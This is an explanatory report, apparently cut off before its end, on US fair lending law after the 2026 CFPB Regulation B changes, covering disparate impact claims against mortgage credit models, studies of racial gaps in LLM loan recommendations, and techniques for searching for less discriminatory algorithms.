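Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress acted and has held it consistently. The 1977 interpretation fits that description much better than the 2026 one. Congress also gave the agency in charge of Regulation B the power to write rules that are "necessary or proper" to carry out ECOA's purposes. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago cited that power when it upheld the ban on discouraging people from applying. A future CFPB might use it to restore the effects test, but a court would then have to decide whether the rule exceeded the statute.

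Lenders have another defense under ECOA, which protects a lender that acted in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a decision it made after July 21, 2026 will probably invoke this protection. It is less clear that the protection applies when a rule merely fails to prohibit a practice.

Losing disparate impact claims under ECOA would matter little for most racial disparities in mortgages, because borrowers can sue under the Fair Housing Act and can't collect damages under both laws for the same transaction. But ECOA gives borrowers five years to sue instead of two, and it covers some characteristics that the Fair Housing Act doesn't, such as income from public assistance. If a mortgage model gives applicants lower scores because their income comes from disability benefits, that is disparate treatment under ECOA. If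 the lower scores result only from neutral inputs, a challenge based on the effect on recipients of public assistance would need either a court that rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA or a state law that allows the claim.

### What bank examiners stopped reviewing

The CFPB's rule followed other moves by the Trump administration to reduce fair lending supervision, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed disparate impact from its examination handbook and told its examiners to stop requesting or reviewing information about a bank's disparate impact risk. The FDIC made a similar change to its own manual that August.

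Examiners still look for disparate treatment, and HMDA data still help them choose which lenders to examine. If a lender's strict limit on borrowers' debt produces a racial gap in denials, an examiner can check whether the lender applied the limit equally to everyone. If it did, the examiner ends the review without asking whether the limit is stricter than it needs to be, or whether another policy would control losses as well with a smaller gap.

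The change matters even more for credit models. If a model doesn't use race, comparing similar files will not reveal a problem with its scores. An examiner can then check only whether someone chose an input as a stand-in for race and whether staff overrode the scores unevenly.

Fewer reviews will probably also lead to fewer federal lawsuits, because ECOA requires regulators to refer a suspected pattern of discriminatory denials to the Justice Department, and examiners who do fewer reviews are likely to find fewer patterns to refer. Lenders still have a reason to keep testing. A borrower denied in late 2026 has until late 2031 to sue under ECOA, and by then the regulation and the people enforcing it may have changed.

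### State laws and state enforcement

Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. ECOA leaves state credit discrimination laws in force unless they conflict with it, and the CFPB may not find a conflict if it determines that the state law protects applicants more than ECOA does. Executive Order 14281 nevertheless directed the US attorney general to look for federal grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws.

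New Jersey went further than most states in December 2025, when its civil rights agency adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers lending, housing and jobs. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

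The argument is hard to make for mortgages because the Fair Housing Act already exposes the same lenders to disparate impact claims, and the Supreme Court did not think this forced them to discriminate. The association could still win if New Jersey's rule requires more than the federal act does. The Court's 2015 majority warned that disparate impact claims without adequate limits could lead to racial quotas and raise constitutional problems.

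Massachusetts has used state law against an underwriting model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company whose model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be turned down or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up such testing. The case ended without a court ruling and did not involve mortgages. But a mortgage model that scores applicants by their neighborhood has much the same weakness, because it also judges a person partly by the average record of a group.

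Other states have made their positions clear in different ways:

- **New York** bans discrimination in granting credit and in setting its "rates, terms, or conditions", so its law covers pricing models too. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the state's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.
- **Illinois** has a separate ban on discrimination in credit, which Greenberg Traurig lists with New York's as a law that courts and state agencies have read to allow disparate impact claims.
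- **California** wrote discriminatory effects into its fair housing statute, which also covers home loans, so a plaintiff there does not depend on a court's reading of ambiguous words.
- **Maryland** added protection against policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026.

Fourteen state attorneys general said in joint guidance issued on September 17, 2026, that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including those in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

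States have less power to investigate national banks than they have over other lenders. In 2005, after new HMDA data showed racial gaps in high-priced loans, New York's attorney general asked several national banks for their private lending records. The banks' trade group and their federal regulator sued to stop the inquiry. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce its fair lending law but may not demand the bank's records on its own authority. A state therefore needs enough evidence to file a case before it can see the bank's credit scores and model. Public HMDA data are one of the few sources it can use at that stage.

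### Who can bring a claim over a mortgage model

The table shows the position in December 2026 for a claim that a neutral mortgage model has an unjustified racial effect.

| Law | Private borrower | Federal agency | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Yes | Yes in law (HUD and the Justice Department), but current policy is against it | Sometimes, on behalf of its residents |
| ECOA | Only if the court rejects the CFPB's reading | Not the CFPB under its own rule; current policy is against it at other agencies | Uncertain, and the court would have to reject the CFPB's reading |
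| New Jersey law | Yes, though the state's new rule is under challenge | No | Yes, with the same caution |
| Massachusetts law | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York and Illinois law | Yes | No | Yes |
| California law | Yes | No | Yes |

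## Proving or defending a disparate impact claim about a model

A disparate impact claim has three steps. The borrower must show that a lender's policy causes a racial gap. The lender must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the lender does, the borrower can still win by showing that another policy would serve that purpose with a smaller gap. Courts developed these steps for hiring tests and zoning rules, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a credit model.

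### From *Griggs* to "robust causality"

In *Griggs* (1971), a case about Duke Power's diploma and test requirements, the Supreme Court objected to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". An employer could keep a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants if the test reasonably measured job performance. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court added that a racial imbalance alone does not prove a case.

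HUD's 2013 regulation on the Fair Housing Act divides the work between the two sides:

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borrower | The practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect |
| 2 | Lender | The practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest |
| 3 | Borrower | Another practice could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect |

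In an August notice, HUD (2026) still described its repeal of this regulation as a proposal. Courts would probably keep similar steps without the regulation, because the U.S. Supreme Court discussed the same elements in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) and drew on older employment cases for them.

That decision also made step one harder. A borrower who relies on a statistical gap must identify the policy that caused it, and the Court called for a "robust causality requirement" so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create. The Dallas nonprofit in the case had shown that Texas approved tax credits for 49.7 percent of proposed apartments in areas with almost no white residents, but only 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white. The case then went back to the U.S. District Court for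 the Northern District of Texas, which found in *Inclusive Communities Project Inc v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016) that the nonprofit had not proved step one.

Courts dismiss some claims before the borrower sees any internal records. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas read the robust causality requirement as stricter than HUD's regulation and upheld the dismissal of a suit against landlords who refused housing vouchers (*Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019, Justia). In *Pleading for Housing Justice*, Morris-Sammons (2025) argues that the requirement leads courts to ignore the history of segregation when they look for a cause.

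Causation should be easier to prove for a model than for most housing decisions, at least once the borrower has access to the model. The Supreme Court doubted that a single decision about where to build is a policy, and noted that many factors affect such decisions. A credit model, by contrast, applies one formula to thousands of people, and an expert can rerun it with one part changed.

### Separating disparate impact from disparate treatment

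These three steps apply only to a neutral policy. If a model uses race, the borrower has a disparate treatment claim, and the lender can't defend against it by showing that race improves the predictions.

An experiment on large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots, shows the difference. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real HMDA applications from 2022 and made six copies of each that differed only in the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

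The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested rates 35 basis points higher. At low credit scores, the gaps grew to about 13 percentage points and 47 basis points. All eight models the researchers tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Only race differed within each comparison, so this is disparate treatment, the term Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) use in conference slides on the same study.

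The slides also report a test that can measure both kinds of disparity. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 loans from Freddie Mac's records, with the borrowers' actual credit scores, and either hid or stated each borrower's race. The table shows how much higher the model's suggested rates were for Black borrowers than for the others.

| | No controls | Controlling for credit score, DTI and LTV |
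|---|---|---|
| Race hidden | 30 basis points | 6 basis points (not significant) |
| Race stated | 68 basis points | 43 basis points |

When race is hidden, the 30-point gap comes from neutral facts, mostly credit scores and debts, so it is a disparate impact, which a lender might be able to justify. Stating race widens the gap by another 38 points. That increase is disparate treatment, and a lender could not justify it.

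Few lenders would give a model an applicant's race, but names and addresses can reveal it. When Bowen and colleagues replaced stated race with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates. When they used cities instead of names, the interest rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

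A newer study, *Hidden in the Reasons*, varied the neighborhood instead. It gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in 2023. One version listed the income level and minority share of the real census tract, and the other listed those of a nearby, mostly white tract. Three of the models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York. The fourth model had almost no gap in its decisions but gave more reasons for denying the minority-tract version.

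The prompt included the tract's minority percentage, which is itself information about race, although the paper treats the neighborhood's makeup as a neutral stand-in. A lender that gave its model this number would probably face a disparate treatment claim. The models also received no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighborhood.

The two studies had different results on whether instructions help. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and about 60 percent of its rate gap. In the newer study, telling a model to act as a fair lending examiner raised one average gap from 12.0 to 14.1 points, while telling it to ignore the neighborhood cut the same gap to 5.6. A lender therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions. Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so these gap sizes may not apply to current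 systems.

### Step one: the policy, the pool and the gap

A borrower can challenge the whole model, a single input or the cutoff. The choice affects the rest of the case:

- **The whole model** is the easiest to connect to the gap, because its scores lead directly to the denials. But the lender can then defend it as a whole, and most models predict something useful.
- **One input**, such as the census tract, is easier to attack as unnecessary. The borrower has to show how much of the gap it causes, which is difficult if other inputs carry the same information.
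- **The cutoff** may be the best target if the model ranks applicants well but the lender denies people whose loans would be profitable.

Title VII lets workers challenge an entire hiring process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, though a borrower could argue for the same approach when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

The lender may answer that unequal incomes and credit histories cause the gap, and that it created neither. The Supreme Court's language about disparities that defendants did not create gives this argument some support. But if existing inequality were a complete answer at step one, *Griggs* would have come out the other way. Duke Power had not created the difference in schooling between its Black and white applicants, but its diploma requirement turned that difference into a difference in jobs. It makes more sense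 to ask at step one whether the policy causes the gap in approvals, and to consider the reasons for the policy at step two.

The right comparison pool is usually everyone to whom the lender applied the policy. If the borrower challenges a model, the pool excludes applicants whom the lender turned down before scoring them. The lender may want to compare only "qualified" applicants, which is fair if the qualification is separate from the challenged policy. But if the borrower challenges a DTI limit of 43 percent, a pool of only applicants who meet it leaves out everyone the limit hurt. If the lender publishes a minimum credit score, even the full applicant pool may leave out people the policy hurt, because those who know they will fail may never apply.

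There is no fixed threshold for when a gap is large enough to matter. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. Lenders used the adverse impact ratio (AIR) and similar measures to look for gaps that were statistically significant and large enough to matter. But they set different thresholds, and participants said regulators had given no concrete guidance.

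### From public HMDA data to the lender's own records

Public HMDA data can show that a lender denies Black applicants more often and that income, DTI and LTV don't explain the whole gap. They can't show which policy caused the rest of the gap, because they don't indicate whether a model, a fixed rule or an underwriter made the decision.

Adding credit scores doesn't fully solve this, since Bhutta and colleagues had them and still could not explain the whole gap. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found gaps in access to loans between minority borrowers and otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. A lender's overall denial gap may therefore come from its staff, even if its model narrows that gap.

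A borrower whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand the lender's records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The most useful ones are:

- each applicant's score and every input, including for denied applicants
- each version of the model, with its cutoffs and the dates when the lender used it
- the training data and the exact definition of the target
- every case in which an underwriter overrode the model, with the reason
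- the lender's own tests for disparities, and the alternatives it considered

The model version matters because a gap measured over a whole year can combine the effects of two policies. If the lender replaced its model in July, an outsider without application dates can't tell whether the old model or the new one produced most of the denials.

The internal tests may be the most revealing, though a lender may claim legal privilege over some of them. At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, business executives could reject compliance staff's recommendation of a less discriminatory model and accept the legal risk. A record of such a decision would help a borrower at step three. Many lenders also withhold race data and test results from model developers, so the borrower's lawyers should question the compliance staff as well as the developers.

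### Step two: accuracy at predicting what?

A lender will usually defend its model as accurate, but accuracy matters only if the model predicts something the lender may legitimately care about. Repayment clearly qualifies, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes.

The cutoff needs its own justification. If a lender gains $g$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $\ell$ on a default, it breaks even at a default probability of

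$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

A lender with a gain of $3,500 and a loss of $40,000 has a $p^*$ of 8 percent and can readily defend a cutoff at that level. If it denies everyone above 4 percent, it turns away profitable customers and needs another reason for the lower cutoff, such as limited capital.

There is disagreement about whether anything besides credit risk can justify a gap. In their study of mortgage rates, Bartlett and colleagues took the narrow view that only credit risk can. Under that view, a lender cannot defend a model that predicts who will accept a high price without shopping around, however accurate the model is.

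Lenders can reply that risk is only one of their costs. Suppose an investor pays $4,000 extra for a loan and expects to earn it back through $1,000 a year in additional interest. If the borrower refinances after one year, the investor loses $3,000. Predicting early repayment (prepayment) protects against this kind of loss. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists both cost and profitability as possible justifications, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that entrepreneurs need "latitude to consider market factors".

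The reply is convincing for prepayment and other costs the lender can measure, but much weaker for profit in general. If higher profit were enough, a lender could justify overcharging any group that shops around less. Step three would offer little protection, since a fairer price would rarely be as profitable. A court that accepts prepayment as a justification should still ask for evidence that the model predicts it. If Black borrowers refinance less often, pricing for prepayment should lower their rates.

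A model trained on past prices is hard to justify under either view. Its accuracy shows that it can reproduce the lender's past pricing decisions, but those are the kind of decisions the borrower is challenging. Duke Power would have had the same problem if it had defended its test by showing that high scorers were the people its managers had always promoted.

The lender could argue that past prices reflect risk, but the Freddie Mac loans in Bowen and colleagues' slides offer little support for this. Borrowers whose rate spread was one standard deviation higher were 2.7 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, but the relationship disappeared after controls for the credit score and the language model's suggested rate. Prices may contain more information about risk in other markets, since Freddie Mac buys only loans that meet its standards. But a lender that wants to predict default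 can train a model on default, and if it hasn't, the borrower can propose that as an obvious alternative.

Even for a model that predicts default, matching past default rates is not a complete defense. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the lender considers a model low risk if its predicted default rates for each group are in line with past rates. That check can show that the model doesn't exaggerate the difference in default risk between groups, but not that the lender needs this model rather than one with a smaller gap in approvals.

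### Step three: how much accuracy an alternative may cost

In *Inclusive Communities*, the trial court required the Texas agency to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The appeals court reversed because HUD's regulation puts that burden on the plaintiff. This matters for models because, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains, straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or a large part of its training data, and the lender controls both.

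A borrower with access to the model has a better chance of succeeding than they would against many older policies. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that there are often many equally accurate models, some with a larger disparate impact than others.

The outcome is less clear if the alternative is slightly less accurate. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. The paper also describes three tolerances that lenders use in practice, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose the lender's current model is 80 percent accurate, with a margin of error of half a percentage point. Its previous model was 76 percent accurate, and the alternative is 78.5 percent accurate.

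| Tolerance | Does the alternative qualify? |
|---|---|
| Within two percentage points of the current model | Yes |
| Within the current model's margin of error | No |
| Better than the lender's previous model | Yes |

The margin of error is a poor legal standard because it depends on the amount of test data. A small lender with a margin of three points would have to accept a much less accurate alternative than a large lender with a margin of half a point.

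Lenders often tolerate very little loss in a model's performance. Participants told Black and colleagues about developers who rejected any loss, and one recalled hearing that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another participant objected that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, so they could hardly call a smaller loss unacceptable when it would reduce a racial gap. Borrowers' lawyers should look for such a retraining threshold in discovery. It would show how much performance the lender was willing to lose for convenience, though it doesn't set a legal standard.

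The comparison should also be fair to the lender. An expert who builds an alternative in 2027 can use repayment data that did not exist when the lender chose its model in 2024. It is better to train the alternative on the data available in 2024 and test both models on later loans.

### One lender, from both sides

Suppose the public HMDA file shows that in one year a lender denied 24 percent of its 1,000 Black homebuyer applicants and 12 percent of its 4,000 white ones. Several denied applicants sue under the Fair Housing Act. The lender moves to dismiss, arguing that a gap in denials doesn't identify a policy. The applicants point to the software vendor's brochure, which advertises that the lender's model uses the past default rate in each census tract. The judge allows discovery, and the records show where the gap arose.

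| Stage | Black applicants | White applicants | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials before scoring | 60 | 160 | 2.0 points |
| Denials by the model | 188 | 384 | 9.2 points |
| Model denials that underwriters reversed | −8 | −64 | 0.8 points |
| Final denials | 240 of 1,000 | 480 of 4,000 | 12.0 points |

Underwriters approved 17 percent of the white applicants whom the model had rejected, but only 4 percent of the Black applicants it had rejected, which suggests a separate disparate treatment claim. The borrowers' lawyers would want to read the files of the applicants the model rejected.

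The model denied 20 percent of 940 Black applicants and 10 percent of 3,840 white applicants. The lender argues that the AIR is 0.89, well above four-fifths, and that differences in credit explain the gap. The borrowers answer that the denial rate is twice as high for Black applicants and that $z$ is 7.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Their expert reruns the model with every applicant's tract default rate set to the city average. Denials fall to 140 for Black applicants and rise to 400 for white applicants, which cuts the gap from 10 points to 4.5. The borrowers can now attribute more than half of the model's gap to a specific policy, the use of the tract default rate, which is probably enough for step one.

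**Step two.** The lender gains $3,500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $40,000 on each default, so its cutoff of 8 percent matches the break-even point. The lender also shows that adding the tract default rate raises the model's AUC for default from 0.775 to 0.780. The borrowers reply that many of the past defaults followed a factory closure, and that using the input means judging people by their neighbors. Those are reasons to doubt how useful the input will be in future, but the lender probably wins this step because it has a legitimate aim and evidence that the input serves it.

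In step three, the borrowers' expert retrains the model without the tract default rate and sets the cutoff so that the lender approves the same number of people.

| | Lender's model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants denied | 188 of 940 (20%) | 150 of 940 (16%) |
| White applicants denied | 384 of 3,840 (10%) | 422 of 3,840 (11%) |
| AUC for default | 0.780 | 0.775 |

The alternative model halves the gap by, in effect, approving 38 more Black applicants and 38 fewer white ones. The lender's model predicts 5 defaults among those Black applicants and 3 among those white applicants. If that is right, the switch would add two defaults and cost the lender $87,000 out of a profit of about $11 million. The alternative model predicts 3 defaults in each group, so the switch would cost nothing extra. Nobody can check which prediction is right for the Black applicants, because the lender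 denied them. Even if it had approved them, 38 loans would be too few to distinguish an expected 3 defaults from an expected 5.

The result depends on the legal standard. If the court requires an equally effective alternative, the lender can point to the lower AUC and the $87,000. If the alternative only has to serve the lender's legitimate needs, the borrowers should win, because a possible loss of less than 1 percent of profit hardly makes the tract default rate necessary. Their case is stronger if the lender's own policy is to retrain a model only after its AUC falls by 0.02.

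The lender would be much worse off if it had trained its model to predict high-priced loans. Suppose that model had an AUC of 0.85 for past prices but only 0.70 for default. The lender could not easily satisfy step two. A model trained on default would predict risk more accurately and, if its gap were smaller, would also be a less discriminatory alternative.

If the borrowers win, the court can order the lender to stop using the tract default rate. An order requiring equal approval rates would be much harder to defend legally. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that remedies should concentrate on ending the offending practice by race-neutral means, and that racial targets or quotas could raise difficult constitutional questions.

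## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can look for a model with a smaller racial gap before anyone sues. The borrowers' expert in the example above found one by removing a single input. A lender has more options than the expert did, because it controls the training data, the settings and the cutoff. Some search methods use applicants' race only to compare finished models, and others use it during training. A few use it in the decision itself, which is disparate treatment.

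### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Accuracy counts a model's mistakes but ignores who suffers from them. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants want loans, and 900 in each group would repay. Two models each make 300 mistakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good Black applicants denied | 140 | 100 |
| Good white applicants denied | 60 | 100 |
| Bad applicants approved, in each group | 50 | 50 |
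| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Black approval rate | 81% | 85% |
| White approval rate | 89% | 85% |

Different models can often predict the same outcome about equally well while differing in their individual predictions, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

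Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas work out when such an alternative must exist in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They rate a lender's decisions by

$$U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of good applicants that the lender approves, FPR is the share of future defaulters that it approves, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second kind of result. If decisions may be partly random, a rule with equal approval rates and at least the same $U$ exists whenever the lender's current $U$ is no higher than

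$$U^* = 1 - \min\!\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $BR_1$ and $BR_2$ are the shares of each group that would repay, with group 1 having the higher share. Across both groups, $n_+$ people would repay and $n_-$ would default.

Suppose a lender has 8,000 white applicants, of whom 97 percent would repay, and 2,000 Black applicants, of whom 94 percent would. With $\lambda = 1$, $U^*$ is about 0.975. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 97 percent of the white applicants and 94 percent of the Black applicants, and its $U$ would be 1. It could equalize the approval rates by rejecting 240 white applicants who would repay, which would lower $U$ to 0.975.

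Real models are far less accurate than that. When $\lambda$ is 1, a model's best $U$ across all cutoffs is its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a common measure in credit scoring. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees used 0.5 as an example of a lender's baseline. A lender with a model at that baseline can't argue that equal approval rates are mathematically impossible at its level of accuracy.

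But the theorem covers every possible way to divide the applicants, including ones that would require knowing who will default. As the authors acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that a lender can build a suitable model from the facts on an application.

Finding the best alternative is also hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible gap. So as long as the law requires only a meaningful improvement, the difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

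Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a more practical method for simple linear models. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025), the method either finds the linear model with the smallest disparity that meets the lender's business constraints or reports that no such model exists. This result applies to the dataset the lender used and may not hold for new applicants.

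### How much predictions change when a lender retrains a model

Equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants even if they differ only in their training samples. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by training the same type of model 101 times, each time on a new random sample of the training data. They then compared the 101 predictions for each person in a separate test set. If $B_0$ models predict one outcome and $B_1$ predict the other, the person's *self-consistency* is

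$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}, \qquad B = B_0 + B_1$$

Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. On the COMPAS reoffending dataset, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter of them, the models split almost evenly.

Such results could be due to small datasets, so Cooper and colleagues also used 2017 HMDA records, 244,107 from New York and 576,978 from Texas. In one test, they let the 101 models vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. That excluded people for whom at least 15 models disagreed with the majority. In another test, each of the 101 voters was a group of models, which made the votes more stable and left fewer people without a prediction. The table gives false negative rates for random forests on the New York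 data.

| | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.7 points |
| Vote of single models | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 points |
| Vote of groups of models | 8.0% | 5.8% | 2.2 points |

The first kind of vote cut errors by at least two-thirds, mostly by leaving out people on whom the models disagreed. Many of a single model's errors therefore probably affect applicants who would have received a different answer if the lender had drawn another training sample.

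Cooper and colleagues found small gaps in error rates in both states before trying to reduce them. These errors are measured against lenders' records, which may themselves be biased, so the small gaps don't show that lending there was fair.

The experiment shows that retraining gives a lender a real choice of models, but a gap measured on one model may be an accident of its training sample. A lender should therefore retrain each candidate several times and compare the average gaps. Cooper and colleagues also object that choosing one model from many is still arbitrary. An applicant near the cutoff may still lose a loan because of which model the lender picked. Letting many models vote and sending disputed cases to an underwriter would help, provided that the underwriters treat applicants equally.

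### Dropping or replacing inputs

When Black and colleagues asked people about their search methods, most named "drop-one" analysis as the main one. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, and checks whether the gap shrinks without much loss of accuracy. Some lenders also sort inputs into green, yellow, and red lists before training. Green inputs have a clear link to credit, yellow ones need study, and red ones cannot be used.

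Drop-one analysis is simple, and the lender uses race only to measure the gap. But it can miss the effect of inputs that carry the same information. If a model has both the applicant's ZIP code and the past default rate in the census tract, removing either one may change little because the other takes its place. Removing both might cut the gap substantially.

In a study based on the Boston Fed's 1990 mortgage data, researchers simulated default outcomes and gave race no direct effect on them. They trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants with about 50 characteristics each, then predicted default for 2,000 others. The predictions differed between Black, Hispanic and white applicants when race was an input, and much of the difference remained when it was not. Also removing the ten inputs most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

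The researchers also fitted a lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little to its predictions, to ten samples from the same simulated population. It kept quite different inputs each time, yet the predictions for each racial group looked similar. The list of inputs in a model is therefore weak evidence of what causes its racial gap.

Removing an input that correlates with race can even widen the gap, if the input corrects for a flaw in another one. Suppose a credit score underrates people who borrowed from finance companies instead of banks. A lender has 400 applicants with the same low score:

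| Past borrowing | Black applicants | White applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance companies | 150 | 50 | 4% |
| Banks | 50 | 150 | 10% |

With a default-rate cutoff of 6 percent, a model that uses where people borrowed in the past approves the applicants in the first row, 150 Black and 50 white. A cautious lender might remove this input because it looks like a stand-in for race, but the model would then predict a 7 percent default rate for all 400 people and deny them all. A lender should check the effect of each removal, and it may do better to replace the flawed input, in this case the credit score, with a more accurate one.

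### Trying many models and settings

According to Black and colleagues, a few lenders search more widely by building thousands of candidate models with different designs. They choose the model with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. As with drop-one analysis, lenders never give the training software applicants' race.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple version of this search on Adult, the income dataset. They trained between 2 and 100 random forests on random samples of the training data, picked the one with the smallest gap on a second set of records, and measured its gap on a third. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times. The more models they trained, the smaller the final gap was on average, with no loss of performance. But the chance that they had picked the best model for the third set fell as the number of candidates grew.

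Samad and colleagues, most of them at NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, suggest trying different types of model first, which takes less computing power than adjusting one type at length. They trained five types on 2021 HMDA data to predict whether a lender would deny an application. The table shows the size of the gap between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants on two measures.

| Type of model | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in precision |
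|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 points | 18 points |
| Nearest neighbors | 4 points | 19 points |
| Single decision tree | 17 points | 14 points |
| Naive Bayes | 5 points | 18 points |
| Random forest | 43 points | 3 points |

The random forest was the most accurate model, with a median accuracy above 67 percent when the inputs excluded demographic data. It had by far the largest gap in false positive rates but the smallest gap in precision. A lender that had not chosen its measure in advance could therefore defend almost any of these models.

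The paper then compares the models in a simulated market where one lender has $1 billion to lend, plotting the expected value of the loans against the share of Black applicants denied. The random forest without race had the highest value but denied more Black applicants, while naive Bayes with race denied the fewest. A lender could not legally use that naive Bayes model, because race would affect its decisions.

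A lender could usefully make the same kind of plot in its own search, but the values in this one mean little. The simulation assumes that every approved applicant repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted. That treats lenders' past decisions as correct, including any that were discriminatory. The data also count purchased loans and unused preapprovals as approvals, although a denial test should leave them out.

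### Adding a fairness penalty in training

Instead of hoping that one of many models has a small gap, a developer can instruct the software to reduce the gap while it trains. Training normally minimizes a *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A penalized loss adds a second term for the difference between groups:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_{g} D(P_g, P_C)$$

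The first part measures how well the scores $s_i$ match the outcomes $y_i$, which are 1 for default and 0 for repayment. In the second part, $P_g$ is the distribution of scores in protected group $g$, $P_C$ is the distribution in the control group, and $D$ measures the difference between them, which is zero if they are identical. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy.

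The developer trains the model with several values of $\lambda$ and compares the results, for example:

| $\lambda$ | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.97 |

The second model is better than the first because it has the same AUC and a smaller gap. The fourth is worse than the third on both measures, so nobody should choose it. Choosing among the second, third and fifth means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which is the unsettled question at step three of a disparate impact case.

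In 2024, NFHA and FairPlay, an algorithmic fairness company, published a test of this method on mortgages, *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, by Merrill, Jones and colleagues. The paper used HMDA records matched to CoreLogic loan data to study about 3.2 million loans made from 2010 through 2016, and separately the 65,250 from the Los Angeles area. The underwriting models predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind within four years. The penalty covered several racial and ethnic groups and women at the same time.

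The authors trained linear and nonlinear neural networks, with 100 combinations of settings for each. The data contained no denied applicants, so they treated the riskiest sixth of borrowers as denied.

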